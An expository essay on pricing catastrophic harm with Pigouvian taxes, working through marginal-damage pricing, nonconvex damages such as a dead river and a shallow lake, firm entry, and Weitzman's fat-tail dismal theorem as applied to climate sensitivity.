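# Pricing catastrophic harm: Pigouvian taxes under thresholds, fat tails and irreversible risk

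## How marginal-damage pricing works and what it assumes

A Pigouvian price, named after the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou (1877–1959), is a tax or other charge on each unit of a harmful activity. It equals the expected marginal damage, which is the harm that one more unit adds, at the best level of that activity. The best-known example is a tax on carbon dioxide. Under such a tax, people still decide how much of the activity to do, but they pay for the expected harm to others. Governments can also limit or ban the activity. Which approach suits a catastrophic harm, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or a disaster caused by advanced AI, depends largely on a few assumptions behind the price.

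### From Pigou to the modern rule

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the activity that causes it. Pigou described the idea without using that word in *The Economics of Welfare* (first published in 1920). He compared an investment's private net product, which the investor collects, with its social net product, which counts what everyone gains or loses. Investors move their money to wherever the private return is highest, which makes national income as large as possible only if private and social returns match. Often they don't. In one of his examples, factory smoke damages buildings and vegetables, and the neighbours pay for extra washing and extra lamps. He called this "a heavy uncharged loss on the community". His other examples include rabbits that overrun the farm next to a game preserve and motor cars that wear out the roads.

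A landlord and tenant can rewrite their lease if it gives either of them bad incentives. People harmed by a factory's smoke have no contract with the factory, so Pigou proposed that the state tax activities whose private return is too high and pay bounties for those whose private return is too low. He cited special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for roads. In discussing these examples, he gave no formula for the size of the tax.

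Most of the analysis behind Pigouvian taxes had already appeared in Pigou's *Wealth and Welfare* in 1912 (Medema 2020). But Banzhaf (2020), in *A History of Pricing Pollution*, found that specialists in pollution hardly cited Pigou before about 1970. Allen Kneese, the leading specialist, wrote of "effluent charges" and drew more on American work about land and shared resources than on Pigou.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) disputed the conclusions that most economists had drawn from Pigou. He argued that if bargaining costs nothing, a factory and its neighbours will reach an efficient deal without a tax. Baumol (1972), in *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities*, defended the tax in principle and restated the rule in its modern form, under which each polluter pays the marginal damage and victims are not compensated.

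Cropper and Oates (1992), in *Environmental Economics*, a survey that cites Baumol's paper for the rigorous treatment, derive the rule from a small model. People's welfare depends on the goods they consume and on pollution. Firms use emissions as an input, much as they use labour, because cutting emissions takes resources away from production. The best outcome then satisfies one condition for every firm:

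marginal abatement cost = sum of the marginal damages to all consumers and all producers

Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting the next unit of the harmful activity. A firm that pays nothing for its emissions increases them past the efficient level, until another tonne is worth nothing to it. A tax equal to marginal damage makes the firm stop where its marginal abatement cost equals that damage.

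Victims get no compensation because they can also reduce the harm. A laundry that is compensated for every sooty shirt has no reason to move upwind, even when moving is the cheapest way to prevent the damage.

### One plant, four policies

Suppose a plant emits e tonnes of a pollutant. Its marginal abatement cost is 100 − e dollars, and each tonne does 40 dollars of harm to other people. With no rule in place, the plant emits 100 tonnes, because cutting below that level would cost it money and earn it nothing.

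Now the government charges 40 dollars a tonne. The first tonnes cost the plant a dollar or two each to cut and save it 40 dollars each in tax, so it cuts them. It keeps cutting until the next tonne would cost 40 dollars to remove, which happens when 100 − e = 40, at 60 tonnes of emissions. The 40 tonnes of cuts cost the plant 800 dollars (the area of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 40) and spare other people 1,600 dollars of harm, so society is 800 dollars better off. The plant also pays 2,400 dollars in tax on its remaining emissions, but that money goes to the government and is not a loss to society as a whole.

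The government has other ways to act on the plant:

- A tax fixes the price of a tonne and leaves the quantity to the plant.
- A tradable cap fixes the total quantity. The government issues a set number of permits, each good for one tonne, and lets firms buy and sell them.
- A hard cap is a legal limit on quantity that no payment can lift.
- A ban is a hard cap of zero. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, include outright prohibition in their range of instruments.

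| Policy | Emissions (tonnes) | Abatement cost | Remaining harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Tax of $40 | 60 | $800 | $2,400 | $3,200 |
| Hard cap of 60 tonnes | 60 | $800 | $2,400 | $3,200 |
| Ban | 0 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

In this example a ban is worse than doing nothing, because the last tonnes each cost close to 100 dollars to remove but do only 40 dollars of harm. If every tonne did 100 dollars of harm or more, the tax would drive emissions to zero, as a ban would.

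With one plant and full information, the tax and the hard cap give the same result, but trading matters when there are several plants. Suppose a second plant also emits 100 tonnes but has a marginal abatement cost twice as high, 200 − 2e. A 40-dollar tax would reduce its emissions to 80 tonnes and the pair's total to 140. A hard cap of 70 on each plant would give the same total, but the cuts would cost 1,350 dollars instead of 1,200. If each plant received 70 tradable permits instead, the second would buy ten from the first at 40 dollars apiece, and the cuts would again cost 1,200 dollars. A single price minimizes the total cost because every plant cuts until its next tonne costs the same. *Efficiency without Optimality*, a history of pollution pricing in the late 1960s, credits the result for taxes to Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*,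 and the result for permits to W. David Montgomery in 1972. A tradable cap therefore fixes the group's total emissions while letting any one plant pay to emit more if another emits less.

A subsidy of 40 dollars for each tonne cut would give the existing plant the same reason to stop at 60. But it would also make polluting industries more profitable and draw new firms into them. Cropper and Oates note that total pollution could rise.

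The plant can also illustrate Coase's objection. Suppose it has one neighbour, and the two can bargain freely. The neighbour will pay up to 40 dollars for each tonne cut, and they settle at 60 tonnes without a tax. If the government then adds its 40-dollar tax, the two together save 80 dollars on every tonne removed, so they cut to 20. The extra cuts cost 2,400 dollars and prevent only 1,600 dollars of harm, which wipes out the whole gain from the bargain. Ralph Turvey pointed out this kind of distortion in 1963. Cropper and Oates grant the point but give it little weight for most air and water pollution, where too many people are involved to negotiate. That seems right, and it applies even more to a harm that could reach everyone alive or people not yet born.

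Cropper and Oates stress that the tax should equal marginal damage at the optimum, which may differ from marginal damage today. Suppose an extra tonne does no harm until emissions reach 40 tonnes, after which the harm rises by 2 dollars with each tonne, to 40 dollars at 60 tonnes and 120 dollars at 100. The right tax is still 40 dollars, the marginal damage at the optimum of 60 tonnes. A regulator who looks only at present emissions of 100 tonnes will charge 120 dollars, and the plant will stop emitting. At zero emissions the next tonne does no harm, so the regulator drops the tax and the plant returns to 100 tonnes. In this case, if the regulator keeps setting the tax to the damage it last observed, emissions never settle at 60 tonnes.

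The other detail is what the tax is charged on. Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, objected that Pigou and many who followed him taxed the factory's product, when in general the tax belongs on the smoke. Fullerton (2001) also places it on the pollutant. A tax on the product gives the factory no reason to make the same goods more cleanly. Textbooks still often show a tax on the product. In CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a tax of about 105 dollars on a plantation crop that sells for 400 cuts output from 80,000 units to 38,000. The example illustrates the gap between private and social cost, but it is a poor guide to what to tax whenever growers could change their methods.

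### Why carbon dioxide suits a price

The standard diagram of a pollution tax leaves out time. Pollock observes in *Environmental Economics* that it seems to imply that damage ends when the activity does, although past activity may leave damage behind. For example, much of the carbon dioxide a power station emits this year will still be warming the planet long after the station has closed.

The social cost of carbon deals with this. It is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Modellers project the economy and the climate twice, once with a small extra pulse of emissions and once without, and take the difference in damage for each future year. They then discount those differences and add them up:

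social cost of carbon = Σ (extra damage in year t) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here r is the discount rate, the rate at which the weight given to future damage falls each year. If a tonne did one dollar of damage every year for a century, its social cost would be about 20 dollars at a rate of 5 percent and about 43 dollars at 2 percent. An efficient carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon along the best path of emissions, though some governments now derive their carbon values from emission targets instead.

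Whatever the right tax rate is, a tonne of carbon dioxide is close to an ideal unit to tax. The harm from many pollutants depends on where they are emitted, and Cropper and Oates point out that the best fee then varies by source. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a cement works in Egypt does the same damage as a tonne from a car in Canada, and one price fits both. Emissions are also cheap to measure, because the carbon in a fuel determines how much carbon dioxide it releases when burned. A government can therefore tax coal, oil and gas by carbon content and give credit to anyone who captures the carbon dioxide.

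The damage per tonne also barely changes over the range that any single emitter controls. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so one plant's choice between 60 tonnes and 100 does not noticeably change the harm from the next tonne. The flat 40 dollars in the example fairly describes what such a plant faces. This reasoning does not apply to large changes, because the next tonne may do quite different harm in a world three degrees warmer.

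### The premises

The plant example works because it satisfies five conditions.

1. Harms add up across sources. In the simplest version of Cropper and Oates's model, pollution is just the sum of everyone's emissions. If the harm from one source depends on where it is or on what the others are doing, no single price per unit is right for all of them. Pigou himself saw a case of this in towns, where the effect of each building depends on those around it. There he wanted an authority with power to limit how much people build and how high, and he compared leaving it to separate builders with having a different artist paint each square inch of a picture.

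2. Expected damage is finite, and someone can estimate it. Expected damage is each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together. The 40 dollars could be a certain loss of 40 dollars, or a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 million. If the sum has no finite value, there is no number to charge, and if nobody can estimate it, the tax may be badly wrong in either direction. Baumol had no illusions about this. *Anatomy of Market Failure I*, an essay on Pigou's theory, quotes his admission that "we do not know how to estimate the magnitudes of the social costs". The essay also gives an example from the economist Bruce Yandle, in which dirty water would do 10,000 dollars of harm to someone who could move away for 5,000. The smaller figure is the right one and the larger is easier to find. For the plant, a tax of 60 dollars where the true harm is 40 would bring emissions down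 to 40 tonnes and waste 200 dollars. An error of that size is tolerable. Baumol and Oates nevertheless thought that the pure method had rarely proved feasible, and proposed choosing an environmental standard first and using a tax to reach it.

3. The marginal condition identifies a single best outcome. *The Economics of Welfare* states this openly as a supposition: only one arrangement of resources makes marginal social returns equal everywhere. If there are several local optima, as Cropper and Oates say a strong enough externality can produce, a correctly calculated tax can hold the economy at the wrong one.

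4. Those who face the charge can pay it. A firm is judgment-proof if it is unable to pay for the harm it might cause, and such a firm is not deterred by the full amount. Suppose each tonne carries the one-in-a-million chance of a 40-million-dollar loss, and the plant pays only after a disaster. If it owns assets worth one million dollars, the price it really faces is one dollar a tonne, and it will emit 99 tonnes. A tax collected in advance avoids this, provided that the firm can afford it.

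5. They respond to the price as the model predicts. If managers ignore the tax, or can hide their emissions, the harm goes on much as before, whatever the rate. Market power is a milder worry. A monopolist already produces too little, and James Buchanan showed in 1969 that a pollution tax on one could do more harm than good by shrinking its output further. Cropper and Oates cite later estimates by Oates and Diana Strassmann in which the gains from cleaner air and water far outweigh that loss. Those estimates concern ordinary pollution by firms that know roughly what a cut will cost them.

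## Damages that flatten out, and why the marginal rule can mislead

The marginal rule is sure to find the best level of pollution only when costs and damages are convex. A damage curve is convex if each extra tonne does at least as much harm as the tonne before it. In the earlier example, where every tonne does 40 dollars of harm, a graph of total cost to society (abatement cost plus remaining harm) against the plant's emissions is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at 60 tonnes. A regulator can reach that point from any starting level by changing emissions in whichever direction lowers total cost.

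A nonconvexity is a shape of costs or damages that allows several local optima. The curve can have two or more low points, and from any one of them every small step leads up, even if there is a lower point further along. Damages often take this shape because there is a limit to what pollution can destroy, as when a river has no fish left for more waste to kill.

### A river that dies at 40 tonnes

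Suppose the plant discharges its waste into a river with a fishery. As before, its marginal abatement cost is 100 − e dollars. Each of the first 40 tonnes does 150 dollars of harm to the fishery. The last fish die at 40 tonnes, and further tonnes do no harm.

The plant now emits 100 tonnes. A regulator who measures the harm from the hundredth tonne finds none, and so sets a tax of zero. A small experiment would support that decision, because cutting ten tonnes costs 50 dollars and saves no fish. Even cutting emissions to 40 tonnes costs 1,800 dollars and saves no fish. But ending the discharge costs 5,000 dollars and prevents 6,000 dollars of damage to the fishery, a net gain of 1,000 dollars.

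| Emissions (tonnes) | Abatement cost | Total cost if early tonnes do $150 of harm each | Total cost if they do $110 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 40 | $1,800 | $7,800 | $6,200 |
| 100 | $0 | $6,000 | $4,400 |

If the early tonnes do only 110 dollars of harm each, the ranking reverses, and letting the river die is 600 dollars cheaper than a complete clean-up. The two options cost the same at 125 dollars a tonne, when the fishery's total loss (40 × 125) equals the clean-up's cost of 5,000 dollars.

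A regulator can't distinguish these two cases by measuring marginal damage. In both, the next tonne does no harm when the river is dead, and more harm than it would cost to prevent when the river is clean. A regulator who starts with a dead river will therefore charge nothing and keep it dead, while one who starts with a clean river will charge 110 or 150 dollars and keep it clean. Both will find that the measured damage matches the tax. To determine which regulator is right, we have to compare total costs with the river dead and with it clean, which requires an estimate of the river's full value.

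An intermediate tax doesn't help either. A tax of 50 dollars would cut emissions to 50 tonnes at a cost of 1,250 dollars, and the river would still be dead. A tax schedule that followed the whole damage curve would do better, because the plant would then have to choose between a 6,000-dollar tax bill and 5,000 dollars of abatement.

### Strong externalities can give an economy several optima

In 1972 William Baumol and David Bradford showed in *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* that this problem is general. An economy's production set contains every combination of goods that it can make with its resources. The set is convex if, for any two combinations the economy can make, it can also make any weighted average of them.

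Suppose a town divides its workers between a laundry and a smoky power station. Smoke does no damage if everyone works at the laundry, because there is no smoke, or if everyone works at the power station, because there is no laundry to dirty. The externality therefore leaves the two endpoints of the production frontier unchanged. Between them, smoke spoils some of the washing, which lowers the frontier. If the frontier falls below the straight line joining the endpoints, the production set is no longer convex.

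How much smoke this takes depends on the frontier's shape without smoke. Suppose the town could make 100 units of either good alone, or 60 of each if its workers split evenly, because some people are better at one job than the other. The straight line between the extremes passes through 60 units of electricity and 40 loads of laundry, so the even split falls below the line once smoke spoils more than a third of its 60 loads. If the workers are all alike, an even split gives only 50 of each in clean air. The frontier is then straight without smoke, and any smoke dents it. Baumol and Oates (2012) make the same point about economies with constant returns in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a chapter from the 1988 second edition of their textbook *The Theory of Environmental Policy*.

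A correctly calculated tax can support a very bad outcome in such a town. Suppose the town has 100 identical workers, both goods sell for a dollar, and each unit of electricity cuts every laundry worker's output by half a percent of a load. If the workers split evenly, the laundry produces 37.5 loads, and one more unit of electricity would cost it 25 cents. A tax of 25 cents leaves the power station with 75 cents a unit, which is what a laundry worker's output is worth. The tax equals marginal damage, and nobody gains by changing jobs. But the town earns only $87.50, the least of any split, when it could earn $100 by specializing in either good. *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities* (Murty, 2006) describes the general case, in which a Pigouvian equilibrium meets the marginal conditions but may not be even a local optimum.

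Baumol and Oates add that taxes cannot remove the source of the problem, which is the shape of the economy's production set. Taxes can move the economy to a different point in the set, but the set's shape depends on technology.

Economists disagree about how often this matters in practice. In a 1986 survey, Paul Burrows doubted that external costs generally produce nonconvexities that matter, and pointed out that even a local optimum may be much better than no policy. Mallory (1988) took the opposite view in *La pollution est non convexe*, arguing that people stop using water for drinking, fishing or canning at particular levels of contamination, and that the marginal damage of a pollutant spikes at each of these levels. In the limit, there could be one nonconvexity for each combination of pollutant and water use.

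Mallory's example is Ville Mercier, near Montreal. A toxic liquid dump opened on sandy farmland there in the 1960s, and its lagoons drained almost as fast as trucks could fill them. An incinerator replaced the lagoons in 1972, but by then the chemicals were in the ground. In 1982 Quebec's environment ministry stopped a giant cannery and farms in six municipalities from using the groundwater, so they suddenly had to find another supply.

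This shows that damage can come in steps, but it is weaker evidence that the steps trap regulators, because Mallory drew the abatement cost curve in his graph to display the problem and knew of no empirical study. Kohn (1985), in *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms*, gives a numerical example in which the production set is nonconvex but a gradually rising tax would still reach the best outcome. The frontier bends inward only where the dirty industry produces more than it would without any tax, so the economy starts on the same side of the bend as the best outcome. In the dead river, by contrast, the local optimum nearest to 100 tonnes is 100 tonnes itself, so Burrows's consolation doesn't help.

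For hard cases, Mallory suggests using a rough cost-benefit analysis to find the right valley, then adjusting the tax gradually within it. Alternatively, he suggests the Baumol and Oates method of choosing a standard and taxing to reach it. He would set the standard near one of the levels at which a use of the water becomes impossible.

### Markets in pollution rights can break down

David Starrett's *Fundamental Nonconvexities in the Theory of Externalities*, also from 1972, is about a different remedy. Kenneth Arrow had traced externalities to missing markets. If victims could sell the right to pollute them, he argued, competitive prices would lead to an efficient outcome. Starrett showed that such a market may have no equilibrium price. The dead river can illustrate his argument, if the fishery makes 6,000 dollars a year from clean water and takes the price of a right as given:

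1. The fishery can sell the plant rights to emit, each good for one tonne.
2. The fishery's loss has a ceiling. At worst it closes and gives up 6,000 dollars.
3. Its revenue from selling rights has no ceiling. At ten dollars a right, it would do better to sell 601 rights and close than to keep fishing. At one cent, it would need to sell 600,001.
4. So at any positive price the fishery wants to sell an unlimited number of rights, while the plant never wants more than 100.
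5. At a price of zero the fishery offers none, and the plant wants 100. No price makes the two numbers equal.

Baumol and Bradford's result concerns the production set of the whole economy, which can be nonconvex even when every firm's own set is convex (Ericson and Kung 2019). Starrett's result concerns the victim's own production set, and it holds whenever the victim can limit its loss by shutting down or leaving. Starrett's result is less of a problem for a tax, because under a tax the victim has nothing to sell. Murty notes that a Pigouvian equilibrium can exist despite this kind of nonconvexity.

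Many readers will find the third step odd, since no river could take 600,001 tonnes and no law would let a fishery sell the right to dump them. Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, blame the breakdown on how Starrett's markets work, not on externalities as such. Land, water and air can absorb only so much waste, so they treat that capacity as a limited resource, divide it among the people concerned, and let them trade it. Papandreou (2003), in *Externality, convexity and institutions*, puts the objection in philosophical terms, arguing that economists have failed to separate the physical description of an activity from the institutional one. The effect of waste on fish is physical, but institutions determine how many rights a fishery may sell. On this view, the nonconvexity comes from how those rights are defined.

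The objection holds for unlimited sales, but better-defined rights don't change the physical damage curve. Suppose the law lets the fishery sell at most 100 rights. Once it has sold 40, the fish are dead, so it may as well sell the rest. It will sell all 100 if the price is above 60 dollars, since 100 × 60 equals its 6,000-dollar profit, and none if the price is lower. At exactly 60 dollars it would accept selling all or none, but the plant wants 40, so still no price per tonne suits both sides. They could bargain over the river as a whole instead. The plant would pay at most 5,000 dollars to keep discharging and the fishery would want at least 6,000, so the river would stay clean, which is the right result when the early tonnes each do 150 dollars of harm.

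Murty reconciles the two positions by separating natural resources in fixed supply, such as a body of water, from pollution, which firms produce. As Boyd and Conley say, trade in the fixed resource need not involve a nonconvexity, but Starrett's nonconvexity remains wherever pollution harms production. Murty's remedy uses quantities as well as prices, and the people affected jointly choose how much pollution to accept.

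### When firms can enter and leave

The analysis so far applies to a fixed number of polluters. Over a longer period firms open and close, so a tax has to produce the right number of firms as well as the right emissions from each. Carlton and Loury (1980) argue in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities* that a tax on each unit of output cannot in general do both.

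In their model an industry consists of identical firms, and new firms enter until none makes a profit. Competition then pushes every firm to the size at which its average cost is lowest. A tax per unit raises average cost by the same amount at every size, so that size stays the same. A higher tax therefore reduces the number of firms but not their size.

Suppose a firm that makes q units has costs of 100 + q² dollars and does 3q² dollars of harm. Its own average cost is lowest at ten units. Counting the harm, the average cost to society is lowest at five units, where it is 40 dollars per unit, compared with 50 at ten units. Marginal damage at five units is 30 dollars per unit, but a tax of 30 dollars per unit still leaves every firm making ten units.

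Carlton and Loury's solution is to add a lump sum for each firm. If d(q) is the harm from one firm, d′(q) is its marginal damage, and harms simply add up across firms, then

lump-sum tax = d(q) − q × d′(q)

In the example, the lump sum is 75 − 150 = −75 dollars, so each firm should receive a $75 subsidy. The government can pay it by exempting the first 2.5 units from the tax. Firms then settle at five units. If harm per unit falls with size, as it might for a steel furnace that smokes heavily on start-up, the lump sum is an extra charge on each firm. If harm depends only on the industry's total output, the tax per unit is enough.

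The published replies are largely about what the tax falls on. Collinge and Oates (1982) said that Carlton and Loury had misspecified the Pigouvian tax. Kohn first described it as a tax on emissions, then corrected this in Kohn (1986) to a tax on output. The difference matters in the example. Suppose the harm comes from 3q² kilograms of smoke that do one dollar of damage each. A tax of one dollar per kilogram raises the firm's costs to 100 + 4q², so average cost is lowest at five units and no lump sum is needed. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, finds that emission taxes and tradable permits are both efficient when small firms can enter and leave freely, but that imposing the same emission limit on every firm is inefficient because too many firms enter and total pollution is too high.

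These replies weaken Carlton and Loury's case considerably, but a difficulty remains when one firm is large enough to change the damage per tonne. If the early tonnes in the river do 110 dollars of harm each, a tax at that rate would charge the plant 11,000 dollars for 100 tonnes that do 4,400 dollars of harm in total, and could close a plant worth keeping. For such cases, Collinge and Oates designed a system of rented emission permits so that both the firm's emissions and its decision to operate would be right. Hamilton, Sheshinski and Slutsky (1989), in *Production Externalities and Long-run Equilibria*, find that when firms can enter freely and polluters can also bargain with their victims, the best outcome requires a nonlinear tax, under which polluting firms pay a franchise tax.

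### A lake with two stable states

In the river example, the regulator could bring the fishery back by ending the discharge, but real ecosystems may not recover as easily. In *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2003), Karl-Göran Mäler, Anastasios Xepapadeas and Aart de Zeeuw studied lakes that receive phosphorus from fertilizer and sewage, and asked whether a tax could lead the communities around a lake to manage it well.

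A shallow lake with little phosphorus is clear, and plants on the bottom hold the mud in place. As phosphorus builds up, algae block the light and the plants die. The mud then releases phosphorus that it had stored, which feeds more algae. In suitably scaled units, the model is

dx/dt = a − bx + x² / (1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and a is the inflow from farms and towns. The term bx is the phosphorus that settles or washes out, and the last term is the release from the mud, which is small when x is low, then rises steeply and levels off as x increases.

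With b = 0.6 and an inflow of 0.1, the phosphorus level x can hold steady at 1/3, 1/2 or 1. The middle value is unstable, so a lake that starts a little below 1/2 drifts down to 1/3 and stays clear, while one that starts a little above drifts up to 1 and stays murky. Harm in the model rises with the square of x, so the same inflow does nine times as much harm in the murky lake as in the clear one.

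Now suppose that many small farms surround the lake, and that a tax on phosphorus brings their total inflow to 0.1. The lake remains clear if it was clear when the tax began, but stays murky for good if it was already murky, so the regulator can't choose the tax without knowing the lake's history.

To restore the murky lake, the regulator has to push the inflow below about 0.09, where the murky state no longer exists, and keep it there until x falls below 1/2. In the model each user's benefit is the logarithm of its own discharge, so a tax 25 percent higher would cut the inflow from 0.1 to 0.08. After that, the lake keeps clearing on its own and the tax can return to its old level. The old level leaves little room for error, because a clear lake turns murky if the inflow stays above about 0.102.

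Recovery also depends on b, the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus. If b is below 0.5, a lake that has settled into the murky state stays there even if the inflow stops, so no tax can clear it.

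## Fat-tailed damages and an average that may not exist

A regulator could in principle find out what it costs to kill a river or cloud a lake. When the damage is uncertain, a Pigouvian price has to be based on the average damage. That average is usually finite because enormous losses are very unlikely, but if the probability of a loss falls too slowly as its size grows, the average is infinite.

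### When the largest possible loss sets the average

The tail of a probability distribution covers its extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of an outcome falls at least exponentially as its size increases. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly than exponentially.

The standard fat-tailed example is a power law. Suppose a loss is always at least 1, and

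chance that the loss exceeds x = x⁻ᵃ

With a = 3, the average loss is 1.5, and the loss exceeds 10 once in 1,000 cases. Under an exponential distribution with the same minimum and average, the loss would exceed 10 about once in 66 million cases.

The average is a/(a − 1) when a is above 1, so it rises to 11 at a = 1.1. At a = 1 it is infinite, because losses between 10 and 100 add about 2.3 to the average, losses between 100 and 1,000 add another 2.3, and so does every further tenfold range.

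There is a limit to what anyone can lose, so the table shows the average when any loss above a maximum counts as the maximum.

| a | Average, losses capped at 1,000 | Average, losses capped at 1 million | Average, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 14.8 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 62 | 1,999 | infinite |

The cap makes no visible difference to the average at a = 3, but at a = 0.5 a cap a thousand times higher raises the average 32-fold. Half of the average of 1,999 comes from the one case in a thousand that reaches the cap. A simulation with 100 random runs would include no such case about nine times in ten, and its average would then be far too low.

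### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that climate change may be a case of this kind. He called his main result the dismal theorem. His model compares today with a time roughly two centuries ahead. Consumption today is 1, and future consumption, after all climate damage, is C. The argument has six steps:

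1. An extra dollar matters more to poor people than to rich ones. Weitzman uses the utility function U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, the value he finds plausible, utility is −1/C, which falls without bound as consumption nears zero. An extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C², so it is worth 10,000 times as much to people left with 1 percent of today's consumption as it is to people now.
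2. For one extra, certain unit of future consumption, society would give up M units today, where M is β times the average of 1/C². Here β is the weight on future welfare.
3. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation s everyone knows. Then M = β × exp(2s² − 2μ), which is finite.
4. In fact nobody knows s, the scale parameter, which sets how widely outcomes spread. Weitzman likens it to the climate's uncertain response to greenhouse gases. People must infer it from n observations, starting from a prior belief that gives each value of s a weight of 1/sᵏ. After they learn from the data, the weight on very large values still falls only like 1/sⁿ⁺ᵏ.
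5. A forecast of C has to average over every possible s. Mixing bell curves of different widths, including a few very wide ones, produces a distribution with a fat tail.
6. M now averages exp(2s²) over weights that fall like 1/sⁿ⁺ᵏ. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of s, so M is infinite. More data makes n larger, but no finite amount of data changes the result.

Weitzman treats an infinite M as equivalent to being willing to give up all output to avoid the risk. He proves the theorem for many distributions with an unknown scale, including the normal.

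The infinity comes from outcomes far out in the tail. Suppose n + k is 20 and μ is zero. Under the tail formula alone, probability times marginal utility keeps falling until consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's, which is too little for anyone to live on, and it rises only below that level.

### What the bounding parameter does

Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on a parameter, λ, modelled on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. He intends λ to represent a whole civilization's trade-off between consumption and the risk of its own end. At η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. His rough figure for one person's life, 100 times annual consumption per head, puts the floor at about 1 percent, and a λ of 1,000 puts it at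 about 0.1 percent.

With the floor in place M is finite, and the theorem becomes a statement about what happens as λ grows: M grows with it, without limit. The floor does the same job as the cap in the power-law example, and the answer depends on it just as heavily. If a catastrophe that ends all life has probability q, then at η = 2 the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid it is

qλ / (1 + qλ)

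For a probability of 0.5 percent, that share is 33 percent at λ = 100, 83 percent at λ = 1,000 (Weitzman's own example) and 98 percent at λ = 10,000. Weitzman thought λ could be estimated at best to within a factor of about ten.

For the same reason, he wanted climate modellers to cut off the tail only after including outcomes in which people lose 99 percent or more of their consumption.

### How fat is the climate's tail?

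The prior belief in step 4 is one of the theorem's weaker premises. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Antony Millner (2013) sees no good reason why the climate's response should act as a scale parameter for consumption growth. He also notes that the principle of maximum entropy, another standard way to represent ignorance, would give large values of s exponentially small weights, and argues that this would make the tail thin. In the normal case, the average would still be infinite, because exp(2s²) grows faster than any exponential in s. A firm upper limit on s would make it finite.

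Weitzman's evidence for a fat tail came from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put it at 3°C, with a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C, and did not exclude much higher values. From the 22 studies behind that assessment, Weitzman took a 5 percent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, for example from thawing permafrost, which raised the two temperatures to 11.5 and 22.6°C. He rounded these down to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

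Those numbers are now out of date. The IPCC's 2021 assessment kept the best estimate at 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and gave a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Its figures leave out most of the extra releases that Weitzman added, so they are not directly comparable with his. But applying his adjustment to 5°C gives about 7°C instead of 11.5°C. The narrower range makes extreme warming look less likely, but we can't infer from it how quickly the probabilities fall beyond 5°C.

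In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, who built DICE, one of the best-known economic models of climate change, had already objected to how Weitzman combined the 22 studies. He pointed out that averaging the studies' 95th percentiles gives a small, imprecise study as much influence as a large one. The right method is to combine the distributions first and then find the percentile. Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), saying that most climate scientists would see the studies as different models, not as repeated measurements from the same one. He added that he would still be disturbed if the 5 percent chance were really 2 percent.

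*Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) shows how much the shape of the tail matters by comparing a power law and a normal curve for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, and the power law has an exponent close to 3. The table shows what each curve implies if greenhouse gases settle at various concentrations, in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent, which converts the other gases to carbon dioxide.

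| Concentration | 400 ppm | 500 ppm | 600 ppm | 700 ppm | 800 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median eventual warming | 1.5°C | 2.5°C | 3.3°C | 4.0°C | 4.5°C |
| Chance of at least 5°C, fat tail | 1.5% | 6.5% | 15% | 25% | 38% |
| Chance of at least 5°C, thin tail | about 0.0001% | 2% | 14% | 29% | 42% |
| Chance of at least 10°C, fat tail | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Chance of at least 10°C, thin tail | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

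At 600 ppm, the two curves give almost the same probability of 5°C of warming, but their probabilities of 10°C differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. Observations near the middle of the range can't show which curve is right.

Another group of critics argue that warming has an upper limit. Christopher Costello and colleagues showed in 2010 that the infinity disappears if temperature is bounded. Nordhaus proposed a limit of about 12°C per doubling, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Millner offers a physical reason for a limit at any given date: the more sensitive the climate, the longer it takes to warm. In his simple model, warming t years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide is

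T = S × (1 − exp(−K√t / S))

where S is climate sensitivity and K is a constant. If K is 0.5, warming after a century is 2.4°C for a sensitivity of 3°C and 3.9°C for a sensitivity of 10°C. However large S is, warming after a century can't exceed 5°C.

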